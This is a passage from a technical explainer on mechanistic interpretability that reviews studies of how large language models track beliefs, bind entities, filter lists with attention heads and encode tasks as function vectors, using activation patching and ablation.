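The model uses these tags in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It copies one piece of reference information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits beside the payload, which is the information the model will need to recall. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and the key from the address, so it attends to the earlier token and copies the payload. The pointer and the address can differ,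 as long as the query and key match.

This mechanism suits a transformer because the model processes the story before the question and cannot compute answers to every possible question in advance. By leaving information in place with an address beside it, the model can later retrieve only what it needs to answer the question.

For the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, the algorithm runs as follows:

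1. Each character, container and drink gets its ordering ID.
2. The token "coffee" receives copies of the IDs of Carla and the cup. These form an address, and the payload beside it is coffee's own ID, "second drink".
3. In the question, the words "Carla" and "cup" pick up the IDs from their earlier mentions and pass them to the last token, where they form a pointer.
4. In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the last token receives the payload "second drink".
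5. In the answer lookback, "second drink" itself serves as a pointer. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and the last token receives the word.

The intermediate step, "second drink", makes the account testable. If the account is right, the last token should at some layers hold the answer's position but not yet the answer.

### An answer that belongs to neither prompt

To find those layers, the researchers patched the residual stream at the last token, a colon. Take the story above as the destination prompt, with the question about Carla and the cup, so that the right answer is "coffee". In the source prompt, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with some other new drink. The question is the same, and its answer is "tea". The patched run can then give one of three answers:

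| What the patched activation contributes | Answer in the patched run |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | coffee |
| The answer word | tea |
| The ordering ID "first drink" | beer |

When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they patched after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The answer lookback therefore takes place between layers 52 and 56.

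"Beer" is not the right answer to either prompt, and the source prompt does not contain the word, so the patched activation cannot have carried it. The activation must have directed the later layers to the first drink in whichever story they were processing. The result is also evidence against a pointer that stores names. A pointer to "Carla's cup" would have led back to "coffee", since Carla fills the cup in both stories.

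These experiments measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the patched model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts for the same swap. Each test used 80 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly without a patch. If the patched model's answers match the algorithm's predictions for all 80 pairs, the true rate for stories of this kind is very likely above 95%. The experiments don't explain why Llama 3 70B gets 5 to 8% of stories wrong.

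The researchers then narrowed down where in the vector the information sits. They collected residual stream vectors from 500 prompts, found their main directions by singular value decomposition, and trained a mask that selects a few of these directions. If P projects a vector onto the selected directions, the patched vector is

h_new = P · h_source + (I − P) · h_destination

so everything outside those directions keeps its value from the destination run. At the last token, this smaller patch had the same effect as replacing the whole vector. A trained search can sometimes find directions that produce the desired output although the model doesn't normally use them. That is less of a worry here, since the whole-vector patch involves no training and gives the same result.

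### The steps before the answer

The test for the binding lookback used a source prompt with the same two sentences in the opposite order. The researchers copied the vector at "beer" from the source run, where beer is the second drink, to "beer" in the destination run, where it is the first. They did the same for "coffee". This changes the information about order but keeps the words the same. If the model uses the proposed algorithm, a pointer to the second character and container should then lead to "beer", so the answer should switch. The intervention worked best at layers 33 to 38.

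Another experiment patched the characters and containers while holding the vectors at the drinks fixed, and the answer switched at layers 20 to 34. In a control that did not hold those vectors fixed, the answer did not switch. This was expected, because the model derives both the address and the pointer from the same IDs, and the two still match if they change together.

| Information | Tokens | Layers in Llama 3 70B |
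|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of character and container | their words in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | the drinks | 33–38 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | last token | 34–52 |
| The answer word | last token | after 56 |

These experiments show where each kind of information is stored and what it refers to, but not which attention heads move it. Prakash and colleagues compared the directions they found with the heads' weight matrices and found that heads in the later layers align with those directions, but they did not patch or remove those heads.

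### When one character can see the other

If Bob can see Carla, he should believe that the cup contains coffee. The two lookbacks cannot produce this answer, because no token in the story has an address that combines Bob with the cup. The researchers propose a third, the visibility lookback, in which the model creates an ID for the sentence that describes who can see whom. The model keeps an address at that sentence and passes a pointer to later tokens, where it uses the pointer to fetch information about the observed character.

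The researchers tested this by patching from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Patching only the visibility sentences changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink at layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching all these tokens together worked from layer 10 onwards. They explain the gap by saying that each single patch changes the pointer or the address but not both.

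This evidence for a lookback is weaker than the evidence from the experiment on the last token, because each outcome could also occur without a lookback. The joint patch replaces everything after the story, so it would also succeed if several heads copied the information forward over layers 24 to 31 without matching a pointer to an address.

The payload of this lookback is also unknown. Accuracy fell when the researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, which would fit a payload that contains the observed character's ordering ID. But with two characters, the observed character is always the other one, so the experiments do not show whether the payload contains that ID or just indicates "the other character".

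### The repeat at 405 billion parameters

Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, again with 80 cases each, and found the same sequence of lookbacks in both. They ran the 405B model in 8-bit precision on a remote server. To save compute, they left out the tests that patch only selected directions, so the evidence at this size doesn't show that the IDs occupy only a small part of the residual stream. The agreement with Qwen matters as much as the agreement across sizes, because Qwen comes from a different developer.

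The mechanism also seems to carry over to the stories in BigToM, which include characters with false beliefs. Llama 3 70B gave similar results there, although the researchers could not repeat every experiment and call the evidence preliminary. In one test, the destination story's answer was "almond milk" and the source story's was "thrilling plot". Patching the last token at layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the other option in the destination story. The answer word appeared after layer 59, slightly later than in CausalToM.

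The model seems to follow the same procedure in both datasets, but the directions that encode the IDs differed considerably. A tool that reads beliefs from the directions found in restaurant stories might well fail on other text.

With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could answer correctly when no character sees another, but none could do so consistently when the story specified who sees whom. The researchers tested the mechanism only in the first of these conditions and only in Qwen2.5 14B, where they again found both the binding lookback and the answer lookback.

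### From two items to twenty

Before the CausalToM study, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract binding ID. To answer a question about the entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the same ID. When they swapped the activations of two attributes, the model kept the original pairing, as expected if the ID travels with the activation. An ordering ID is more specific because it encodes a word's place among words of the same kind. The binding lookback explains how a model can connect a character, a container and a drink that each have their own ID.

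Both accounts fit short lists, but order becomes a less reliable guide to the answer as lists grow. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested models on up to 20 groups of related items and distinguished three mechanisms for finding the answer. Suppose that in the destination prompt Ann likes ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source prompt, Joe likes ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. Patching the last token's activation from the source into the destination, before the model has retrieved the answer, gives a different result for each mechanism.

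| Mechanism | What the last token holds | Answer in the patched run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The model needs the seemingly redundant reflexive mechanism because attention only runs backwards. If the question is who likes pie, the name "Ann" comes before "pie" and cannot store anything about it, so the model needs a pointer that leads straight to the name. To check that this is a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers used a source prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the destination prompt. The patched model did not answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

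In Gemma 2 2B, position determined the answer almost alone at the start and end of a 20-item list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were neighbours of the item that position pointed to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summed this up in a formula for the score of item i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places where the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ varies with the place in the list, being larger in the middle than at the end. Each bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if not, and the weights w are fitted to the model's behaviour. The formula's probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. An account based only on an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item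 the same probability.

Those scores come from Gemma 2 2B, but all nine models the researchers tested, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, showed the same pattern of strong results at the ends of the list and weak results in the middle. Among the Qwen models, position mattered more in the larger ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also reports that, in Gemma 2 2B, the positional account holds at the ends of a list and fails in the middle.

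In a CausalToM story, each of the two items is at one end of the list. The experiments also cannot detect a reflexive pointer, because the source prompt's answer, "tea", does not occur in the destination prompt. They therefore show that a positional pointer is enough for two characters. In a story with many more, Llama 3 70B would probably rely on names and direct pointers as well.

### When the contents change

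In a CausalToM story, nothing moves after the characters have filled their containers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead used prompts about seven boxes, with instructions to add, remove or move objects. The evidence suggests that a model waits for the question and then collects the information it needs, rather than keeping track of every box as it reads. At the last token of CodeLlama 13B, linear probes could detect whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but could locate objects among all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The mechanism for putting an object into a box was much like a lookback.

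When an object is removed from a box, the model instead attaches a "removed" tag to the object without recording which box it left, and this tag makes the object a less likely answer for every box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that models would fail in situations the usual test leaves out, and tried 300 prompts of each kind. They then tried to fix the failures by erasing the tag at the object's token, in one layer at a time.

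| Situation | CodeLlama 13B failures | Llama 3.1 70B failures | 70B failures that erasing the tag fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% | 74% |
| An object leaves one box and later enters another | 62% | 1% | 50% |

The last figure is based on only a few failures. The other two are good evidence that the tag causes many of the 70-billion-parameter model's errors, because removing it restores the missing object. The larger model fails less often but still has the flaw.

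In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found a similar delay in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts swap the contents of two boxes. The models keep the original pairings and apply the swap only when the question asks about a box. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads.

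One group of these heads acts as a pointer. Oh and Demberg patched only where the heads attend, using a source prompt that required the object from a different position. The logit of the object at that position in the destination prompt rose by 6.79. In a control, where the source prompt had different objects but the same positions, the logit of the source's object rose by only 0.26. The study of Llama 3 70B has no such evidence about individual heads.

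### False and nested beliefs

CausalToM also leaves open how a model separates a false belief from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied prompts in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. In models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, they found a few directions that hold the colour, whether it is a belief or a fact. Directions trained to control answers about beliefs had 87 to 95% as much effect on answers about reality.

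A different set of directions, at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact. The researchers patched these directions from a prompt about another object in another colour. The answer switched between blue and red but never to the colour in the source prompt, so the patch transferred the choice between belief and fact rather than a colour. Anyone who examines only where a model stores the value will therefore miss what distinguishes false beliefs from facts.

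Steele and colleagues also argue that a model needs a lookback only if it has to work out a belief from what the character saw. When they changed what the character saw, Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. When the prompt stated the belief, an added clause about what the character saw made no difference. They showed this by editing prompts and did not trace the lookback itself in these models.

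All the CausalToM questions concern what one character believes about a container. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests beliefs up to five levels deep, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is, in stories where each level depends on a different event. When they had to answer directly, four frontier models averaged 73.5% at one level and 20.0% at four. With extended reasoning, the average at four levels was 60.5% on the prose versions of the stories. Human participants, who could not reread the stories, scored 33.3% overall.

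Interventions on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B suggest that the models often go wrong by answering a question with fewer levels. At four levels, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were the right answer to such a question. You and colleagues blocked attention to one paragraph at a time. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph that settles the full question had the largest effect. For these errors, blocking the paragraph that settles the shallower question had the largest effect in 81% of cases in Gemma and 90% in Qwen. Patching also showed that information about each character reaches the last token directly from that character's name in the question, much as the pointers do in CausalToM, and not through the other names.

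## Selecting items from a list in Llama 70B

In the CausalToM stories, Llama 3 70B finds a drink by its place in the story. Many questions instead identify an item by what it is, such as the fruit in a list of objects. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) traced how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers such questions. They found attention heads whose query vectors encode the condition, roughly "is this a fruit?". When they copied these queries into a run on a different list, the model usually picked the fruit from that list.

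The paper calls the model "Llama-70B" and cites the first LLaMA release, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters. But the download name it gives is for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a later release than the one used in the belief experiments. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and 5,120 heads, the same as Chinchilla 70B.

### Six tasks with a shared step

Programmers call this operation a filter. It takes a list and a predicate, a test that each item passes or fails, and returns the items that pass. Sharma and colleagues describe the model's computation in three steps. The model first adds information about each item to that item's activations, for example that a peach is a fruit. It then applies the predicate, and finally puts the result into the form the question requires. The researchers studied the second step, using six tasks that differ mainly in the third.

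| Task | Example question about a list | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Select one | Which is the fruit? | 99.3% |
| Select one, multiple choice | Which is the item of clothing? (answer: its letter) | 98.6% |
| Select first | What is the first building? | 78.4% |
| Select last | What is the last animal? | 87.0% |
| Count | How many vehicles are there? | 67.4% |
| Check existence | Is there a kitchen appliance? | 91.0% |

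Unless stated otherwise, each prompt gives the list, then the question, and ends with "Answer:". The scores below come from prompts that the model answers correctly without an intervention.

### The query of head 19 in layer 35

The clearest example is head 19 of layer 35 (L35 H19). The experiment uses the usual three runs but patches only the head's query.

1. In the source run, the list is cherry, knife, pants and ambulance, and the prompt asks for the fruit. At the final colon the head attends to "cherry", and the researchers save its query.
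2. In the destination run, the list is binder, peach, watch, scooter and phone, and the prompt asks for the vehicle. The head attends to "scooter".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the destination prompt again with the saved query in this head. The head now attends to "peach".

The source prompt does not mention a peach, so the query cannot have encoded that word. The researchers saved the query before the model applied positional encoding, which suggests that the head matches items largely by meaning rather than by their distance from the end of the prompt.

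### Why the search needed a mask over all heads

Changing one head's attention does not necessarily change the answer. Patching L35 H19 alone raised the logit of the target (here, "peach") by 3.5 on average. The next best head raised it by 1.4, and many others by less than 0.1. If "scooter" led "peach" by 7 before the patch (an invented figure), a rise of 3.5 would leave "scooter" ahead. The other heads still carry the request for a vehicle, and self-repair may also counteract the patch.

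Sharma and colleagues therefore learned a mask that gives each head h a value m(h) of 0 or 1, and patched all the queries at the last token at once:

q_new(h) = m(h) · q_source(h) + (1 − m(h)) · q_destination(h)

A head with the value 1 receives the source query, and a head with the value 0 keeps its own. With 5,120 heads there are 2^5120 possible masks, far too many to try, so the researchers searched by gradient for a mask that minimizes

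loss = −logit(target) + mean logit of the other items + λ · Σ m(h)

The first two terms favor masks that make the target score higher than the alternatives. The third penalizes each selected head to keep the set small. With λ = 0.02 and 1,024 training examples, the search selected 79 heads, or 1.5% of the total, mostly in the middle layers. With a smaller λ, the search included heads that added noise, and with a larger one, it excluded heads that the intervention needed.

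*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses gradients to search for heads to remove. Gradients require values that can change gradually, so the paper replaces each yes-or-no choice with a noisy approximation that has a gradient. It then ranks the heads by their learned scores and keeps the top 80.

Together, the 79 selected heads attend mostly to the matching item, even though the loss contains no term for attention. The researchers called them filter heads. They also tried choosing 79 heads by how strongly each one attended to the correct item, or by the effect of patching each one alone, but the heads from the learned mask changed the answer most often.

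Searching for heads by attention can miss whole steps of a computation. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared the heads it found in a vision-language model with an earlier list based only on where heads attend. The top 100 heads on that list included 23 of the 32 that read the described part of the image, but only 3 of the 18 that handle binding or the matching of queries and keys, no more than expected by chance.

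### From fruit to actors, but not to rhymes

Sharma and colleagues measured the heads' joint influence with a causality score, which they defined as the share of cases in which the patched model ranks the target above every other item in the destination list. A patch with no effect scores 0 rather than the rate of a random guess, because the model keeps its original answer. Patching random sets of 79 heads gave a score of 0.

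The researchers found the heads using only questions about types of object, then tested the same heads on other conditions.

| Condition | Causality | Rise in the target's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 9.03 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 | 7.33 |
| The country of a landmark | 0.576 | 7.02 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 | 5.04 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.65 |

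The score for professions is good evidence that the mask selected heads that work for more than fruit and vehicles. The heads clearly fall short on rhymes. Their usual attention pattern also did not appear in examples about counting letters and alphabetical order, so the mechanism seems to apply to meaning and not to spelling or sound.

Nationality is an intermediate case. The model answers 99% of nationality questions correctly, but the patch redirects only half of them. One reason may be that the model does not always retrieve a person's nationality while reading the name, and a query can match only what the item's key already contains. When the researchers put "Recall the nationality of these people" before the list, the score rose from 0.504 to 0.625. A similar sentence raised the score for landmarks from 0.576 to 0.670.

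A query taken from a question about fruit might encode the answer, "cherry", instead of the condition. The patched head would then still attend to "peach", because a cherry resembles a peach more than a scooter. Sharma and colleagues therefore used source prompts whose lists contained no member of the requested category. The patch still worked in 410 of 512 cases (80%), so most of the effect cannot come from a stored answer.

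The queries can also be combined by adding them. When the sum of the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" was patched into a prompt that asked for something else, the model chose the one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 334 of 512 cases (65%).

The queries contain some information about order. When a patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the source prompt's answer, much as it would if it used ordering IDs. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging the query over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions, which raised the scores by 7 to 10 percentage points. The figures in the table include this correction. The information about order may enter through the later filter heads, whose queries already contain what earlier filter heads have written.

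Heads found on any of the "select one", "select first" and "select last" tasks scored at least 0.7 on the others and on multiple choice. But a query from "select first" or "select last" worked poorly in other tasks, probably because it mixes the condition with the instruction to take the first or last match. Heads found on the counting task partly worked for selection, but the selection heads did not work for counting. Counting may therefore use some of the same heads plus others that the study did not identify.

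### What the keys contribute

The patched query should work by matching something in each item's key. To test this, the researchers patched in the query for "fruit" as before, and also swapped the keys of "peach" and an item that is neither a fruit nor a vehicle, such as "watch". If the keys encode the items' meaning, the filter heads should now attend to "watch" and copy its value vector.

The model preferred the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases, a score of 0.783, and that item's logit rose by 8.3 on average. The patched query alone would have favoured the peach, so the keys determine which item passes the test. The researchers used only single-token items, which avoids exchanging keys between words of different lengths.

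Another experiment showed that the match uses only part of each head. The matrix that compares queries with keys is a sum of components, each of which compares one direction in the residual stream at the last token with one direction at the item. Sharma and colleagues learned a mask over these components instead of over whole heads. Patching only the selected components inside the filter heads gave scores of 0.766 for objects and 0.752 for professions. When they patched the selected components in every head, the scores fell to 0.627 and 0.420, which suggests that many of those outside the filter heads added noise.

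It is less clear what the heads write into the residual stream. The researchers patched the heads' outputs from one prompt into another that listed the same items in a different order. This raised the logits of both the item selected in the source prompt and the item at the same position in the second prompt. The heads may write both the item and its position. But a patched output can also influence later filter heads, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

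### Removing the filter heads

The patching experiments show that the heads can redirect the answer. To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers ablated them by letting the last token attend only to the marker at the start of the prompt. The heads still produced an output, but it contained nothing from the list or the question. For each task, the researchers ablated the heads they had found on that task and compared the result with ablating random heads. Accuracy before ablation is 100% because they used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

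| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select one | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select one, multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select first | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select last | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check existence | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Each set contains fewer than 2% of the model's heads, except the "select last" set, which contains 2.8%. The four selection tasks clearly depend on these heads. The 0.4% score on multiple choice is well below chance for a typical six-option prompt, so the ablation may have disrupted more than the choice of an item.

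The model still counts items and checks whether one exists almost as well as before. For existence checks, the search also found no heads that could redirect the answer, and its best set had a low causality score even on the task used to find it. The model must have another way to tell whether a list contains a kitchen appliance, though a programmer might use the same filter for that as for selecting the appliance.

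Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the filter heads were a known type of head. They compared the filter heads with function-vector heads, which encode a task shown by examples in the prompt, and with two types of induction head, one that copies earlier text token by token and one that copies whole concepts. They tested 79 heads of each type on the "select one" task.

| Type of head | Causality | Change in the target's logit | Accuracy after removal |
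|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.863 | +9.03 | 22.5% |
| Function vector | 0.002 | −2.13 | 88.3% |
| Concept induction | 0.080 | +5.23 | 98.2% |
| Token induction | 0.00 | −3.23 | not measured |
| Random | 0.00 | −0.96 | 99.6% |

Only 7 of the 79 filter heads are also function-vector heads, and only one is also a concept induction head. Filter heads and function-vector heads both sit mostly in the middle layers. Removing the function-vector heads still lowered performance by 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that these heads encode something else the task needs, such as the form of the answer. The concept induction heads raised the target's logit, but rarely by enough to make it the highest.

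### When the question comes before the list

Llama 3.3 70B picks the right item in 99.3% of cases whether the question comes before or after the list. But patching the filter heads' queries has almost no effect when the question comes first in both the source and destination prompts.

The order could matter because the model cannot attend to later text. If the list comes first, the model processes "peach" before it reaches the question about fruit, so it has to apply the condition later. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it processes it and store the result there. Computer scientists call the first strategy lazy evaluation, because the program computes a result only when it is needed, and the second eager evaluation. Sharma and colleagues proposed that the model uses both, and that in eager evaluation it writes a flag into the activations of the matching item.

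They first tried to erase the flag by replacing the activations for every item in the list with those for the same word in a neutral text that contains no question. Accuracy fell from 100% to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last. The second result also shows that the model represents list items in much the same way as it does in other text when it has not yet seen a question.

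Erasing the flag may damage the activations in other ways, so the researchers also put the flag on a wrong item. In one example, the list is watch, peach, truck, monkey and knife. Suppose the destination prompt asks for the fruit and the source prompt asks for the vehicle, with both questions placed before the list.

1. In the run on the destination prompt, the researchers replace the residual stream at the last two tokens with that from the source prompt, at a single layer. In an early layer, this passes on the request for a vehicle but not yet the answer.
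2. They replace the activations of "monkey" at every layer with those from a prompt that asks for an animal. In that prompt, the monkey is the match.
3. They replace the activations of each other item with those from a prompt in which that item does not match, such as one that asks for furniture.

If the model compared the items with either question at the end, it would answer "truck" or "peach". When the first step was applied in an early or middle layer, the model consistently answered "monkey". In late layers, the same step copied the finished answer, "truck", from the source run.

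"Monkey" is not a correct answer to either question, so the model must be relying on something at the item itself. The flag also does not seem to record which question it belongs to, since a flag from a question about animals works in a prompt about fruit. The "removed" tag in the box experiments is similar in this respect.

The planted flag had almost no effect when the question came last. This control is weak evidence, because when two prompts begin with the same list and differ only in the question that follows, the model computes the same activations for the items in both, and the patch changes nothing. The neutral-text experiment is better evidence about question-last prompts because the activations could have differed.

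The model uses the two routes in parallel. When the researchers patched queries from prompts with the question first into prompts with the question last, the causality score was 0.398, so the filter heads still encode some of the condition even when the model relies mainly on flags. The model also gets 46.1% right after the flags are removed, which suggests that another route can do part of the selection.

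### What two routes mean for localization

Removing 79 heads ruins the answer when the question comes last, but redirecting the same heads hardly changes the answer when the question comes first. The question, the items and the accuracy are the same in both formats. The claim that these heads select the item therefore holds only for prompts with the question last. A researcher who tested only prompts with the question first could have concluded that the heads do very little.

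Models can similarly fall back on position in lists of names and objects. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in pointers to a name and an answer word that did not occur in the destination prompt, the models used position alone.

Prompt order also matters for the multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla, whose prompts put the question before the options. Wong and colleagues found a correctness score at the end of each option in smaller models. That score would be an eager evaluation, and Chinchilla's content gatherers may read a flag of the same kind. If the question came after the options, the end of an option could not hold such a score.

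But the same parts of the model may produce the answer in both cases. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a blog post, compares prompts that put the question first with prompts that put the options first in three Llama models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On school science questions, this model scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The lists of heads that together supply 80% of the direct effect on the right letter were almost identical for the two orders, and the top heads ranked in the same sequence.

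The post concludes from this that a correctness score cannot be the main mechanism, since the model could not have one when the options come first. Direct effects do not support a conclusion this strong, because they show which heads write the letter but not where those heads get the information about which option is right. The same heads could use flags in one format and the output of filter heads in the other, and the post acknowledges that its analysis could not detect such a difference. In multiple-choice questions, localization may therefore be more stable for the last step than for the selection before it, but no one has yet run the filter-head and direct-effect experiments on the same prompts.

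### Gemma and the smaller Llama

Sharma and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Google's Gemma 2 27B, and some of them on two smaller models. They again identified the heads using questions about objects, then tested them on other conditions. The rows for nationality and landmarks use prompts with the added "Recall" sentence.

| Causality | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
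|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Nationality | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |

Filter heads therefore exist in models from two developers and do not require 70 billion parameters. Most of the scores come from a single sample of 512 examples, so the differences in the first row could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B has a clearer lead on landmarks and nationality. Heads also transferred somewhat less well between tasks in the two smallest models. The researchers suggest that a head in a small model has to perform more functions at once, which would mix the condition with other information in its query.

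In Gemma 2 27B, the condition transferred well between languages. The researchers patched queries from prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai into prompts in each of these languages. All 25 combinations scored between 0.76 and 0.85, so a query from a Thai prompt worked about as well in an English prompt as a query from another English prompt. Changing the list from a single line to bullet points also made little difference.

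The order of question and list mattered as much as it did in Llama.

| Causality in Gemma 2 27B | Patched into a prompt with the question last | Patched into a prompt with the question first |
|---|---|---|
| Query from a prompt with the question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Query from a prompt with the question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

A strong query can override the flags in about two cases in five (0.412). The filter heads can therefore still control the answer when the question comes first, but the queries the model itself forms in that format are usually too weak to do so.

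## Learning tasks and abstract rules from examples in the prompt

In the filtering experiments, the question specified which items the model should look for. A prompt can also give examples of a task without stating it, such as "big: small, hot: cold, tall:". A model that continues with "short" has worked out the task from the examples, without any change to its parameters. This ability is called in-context learning. Two groups of researchers have studied it in models of 70 billion parameters. One looked for the activations that carry the inferred task, and the other traced how a model finds a rule in sequences of random tokens.

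### Function vectors in Llama 2 70B

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a simple test on GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. They then added this average, at layer 12, to a prompt with a new word and no examples. GPT-J gave the right antonym in 24.3% of cases, so the average must carry something about the task. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that supply this information:

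1. Run the model on 100 prompts that each contain ten examples of task t. For each head h, average the output at the last token. Call this average ā(h, t).
2. Write prompts in which the example answers are shuffled, such as "big: cold, hot: small", so that they no longer show a consistent task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with ā(h, t), and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The mean rise over all tasks and prompts is the head's average indirect effect (AIE).
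4. Take the set A of heads with the highest AIE and sum their averages.
5. Add the sum to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

As formulas, steps 3 to 5 are

AIE(h) = mean of [P(correct answer, with h set to ā(h, t)) − P(correct answer)]

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the heads in A

z_new = z + v(t)

where z is the residual stream and v(t) is the function vector for task t. The set A is the same for every task, and only the averages differ.

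| | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 448 | 5,120 |
| Heads in the function vector | 10 | 100 |
| Layer at which the vector is added | 9 of 28 | 26 of 80 |
| Highest AIE of any head | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| Accuracy without examples | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| The same, with the function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy with shuffled examples | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| The same, with the function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |

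The accuracies are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. On 34 further tasks, with no examples in the prompt, accuracy with the vectors was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The test covers only words that each model gets right when given ten examples, so the larger model's higher score is not simply due to better recall of capitals or antonyms.

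Todd and colleagues chose to use 100 heads, so the figure doesn't show how many the task needs. In GPT-J, they tried different numbers and saw little gain beyond ten heads on most tasks. For the larger models, they raised the number roughly in proportion to each model's total number of heads. The strongest head in Llama 2 70B has a smaller effect than the strongest in GPT-J, perhaps because the effect is spread over more heads.

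### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a vector represents a task, it might be possible to build a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues used lists of words and combined three vectors into a fourth:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

They compared this sum with a vector taken directly from examples of the new task, and with the model's accuracy when it sees ten examples.

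| Task on the last word of a list | GPT-J: ten examples | GPT-J: direct vector | GPT-J: sum | Llama 2 70B: ten examples | Llama 2 70B: direct vector | Llama 2 70B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

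The arithmetic works far better in the larger model for capitals and past tenses, but translation into French fails in both models. Llama 2 70B translates 84% of the words when the prompt includes examples, so the function vector lacks most of what the model uses for this task.

The vector must do more than make suitable words, such as the names of capitals, more likely, because that cannot explain antonyms. A fixed shift that turned "big" into "small" would also have to turn "small" into "big", so adding it twice would have to change nothing, which is only true of a shift of zero. In Llama 2 70B, the vector also stops working abruptly when the researchers add it after about layer 48, whereas a vector that directly raised the logits of certain words should still work there. The middle layers must therefore still carry out the task that the vector specifies, which fits the finding that function-vector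 heads do not themselves select items from a list.

The words a vector favours account for part of its effect in some tasks. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors for GPT-J that favour the same words to the same degree as the real ones. On translation into French, the substitute reached 42.0% and the real vector 44.7%, but on capitals the substitute reached only 29.0%, compared with 83.2% for the real vector.

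Function vectors also depend on the format of the prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. It also found heads that encode a concept consistently across formats. They sit in similar layers to the heads that make up function vectors, but are largely different heads. A function vector for antonyms may therefore represent "give the antonym in this kind of prompt" more than the idea of an antonym.

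### The reliability of task and function vectors

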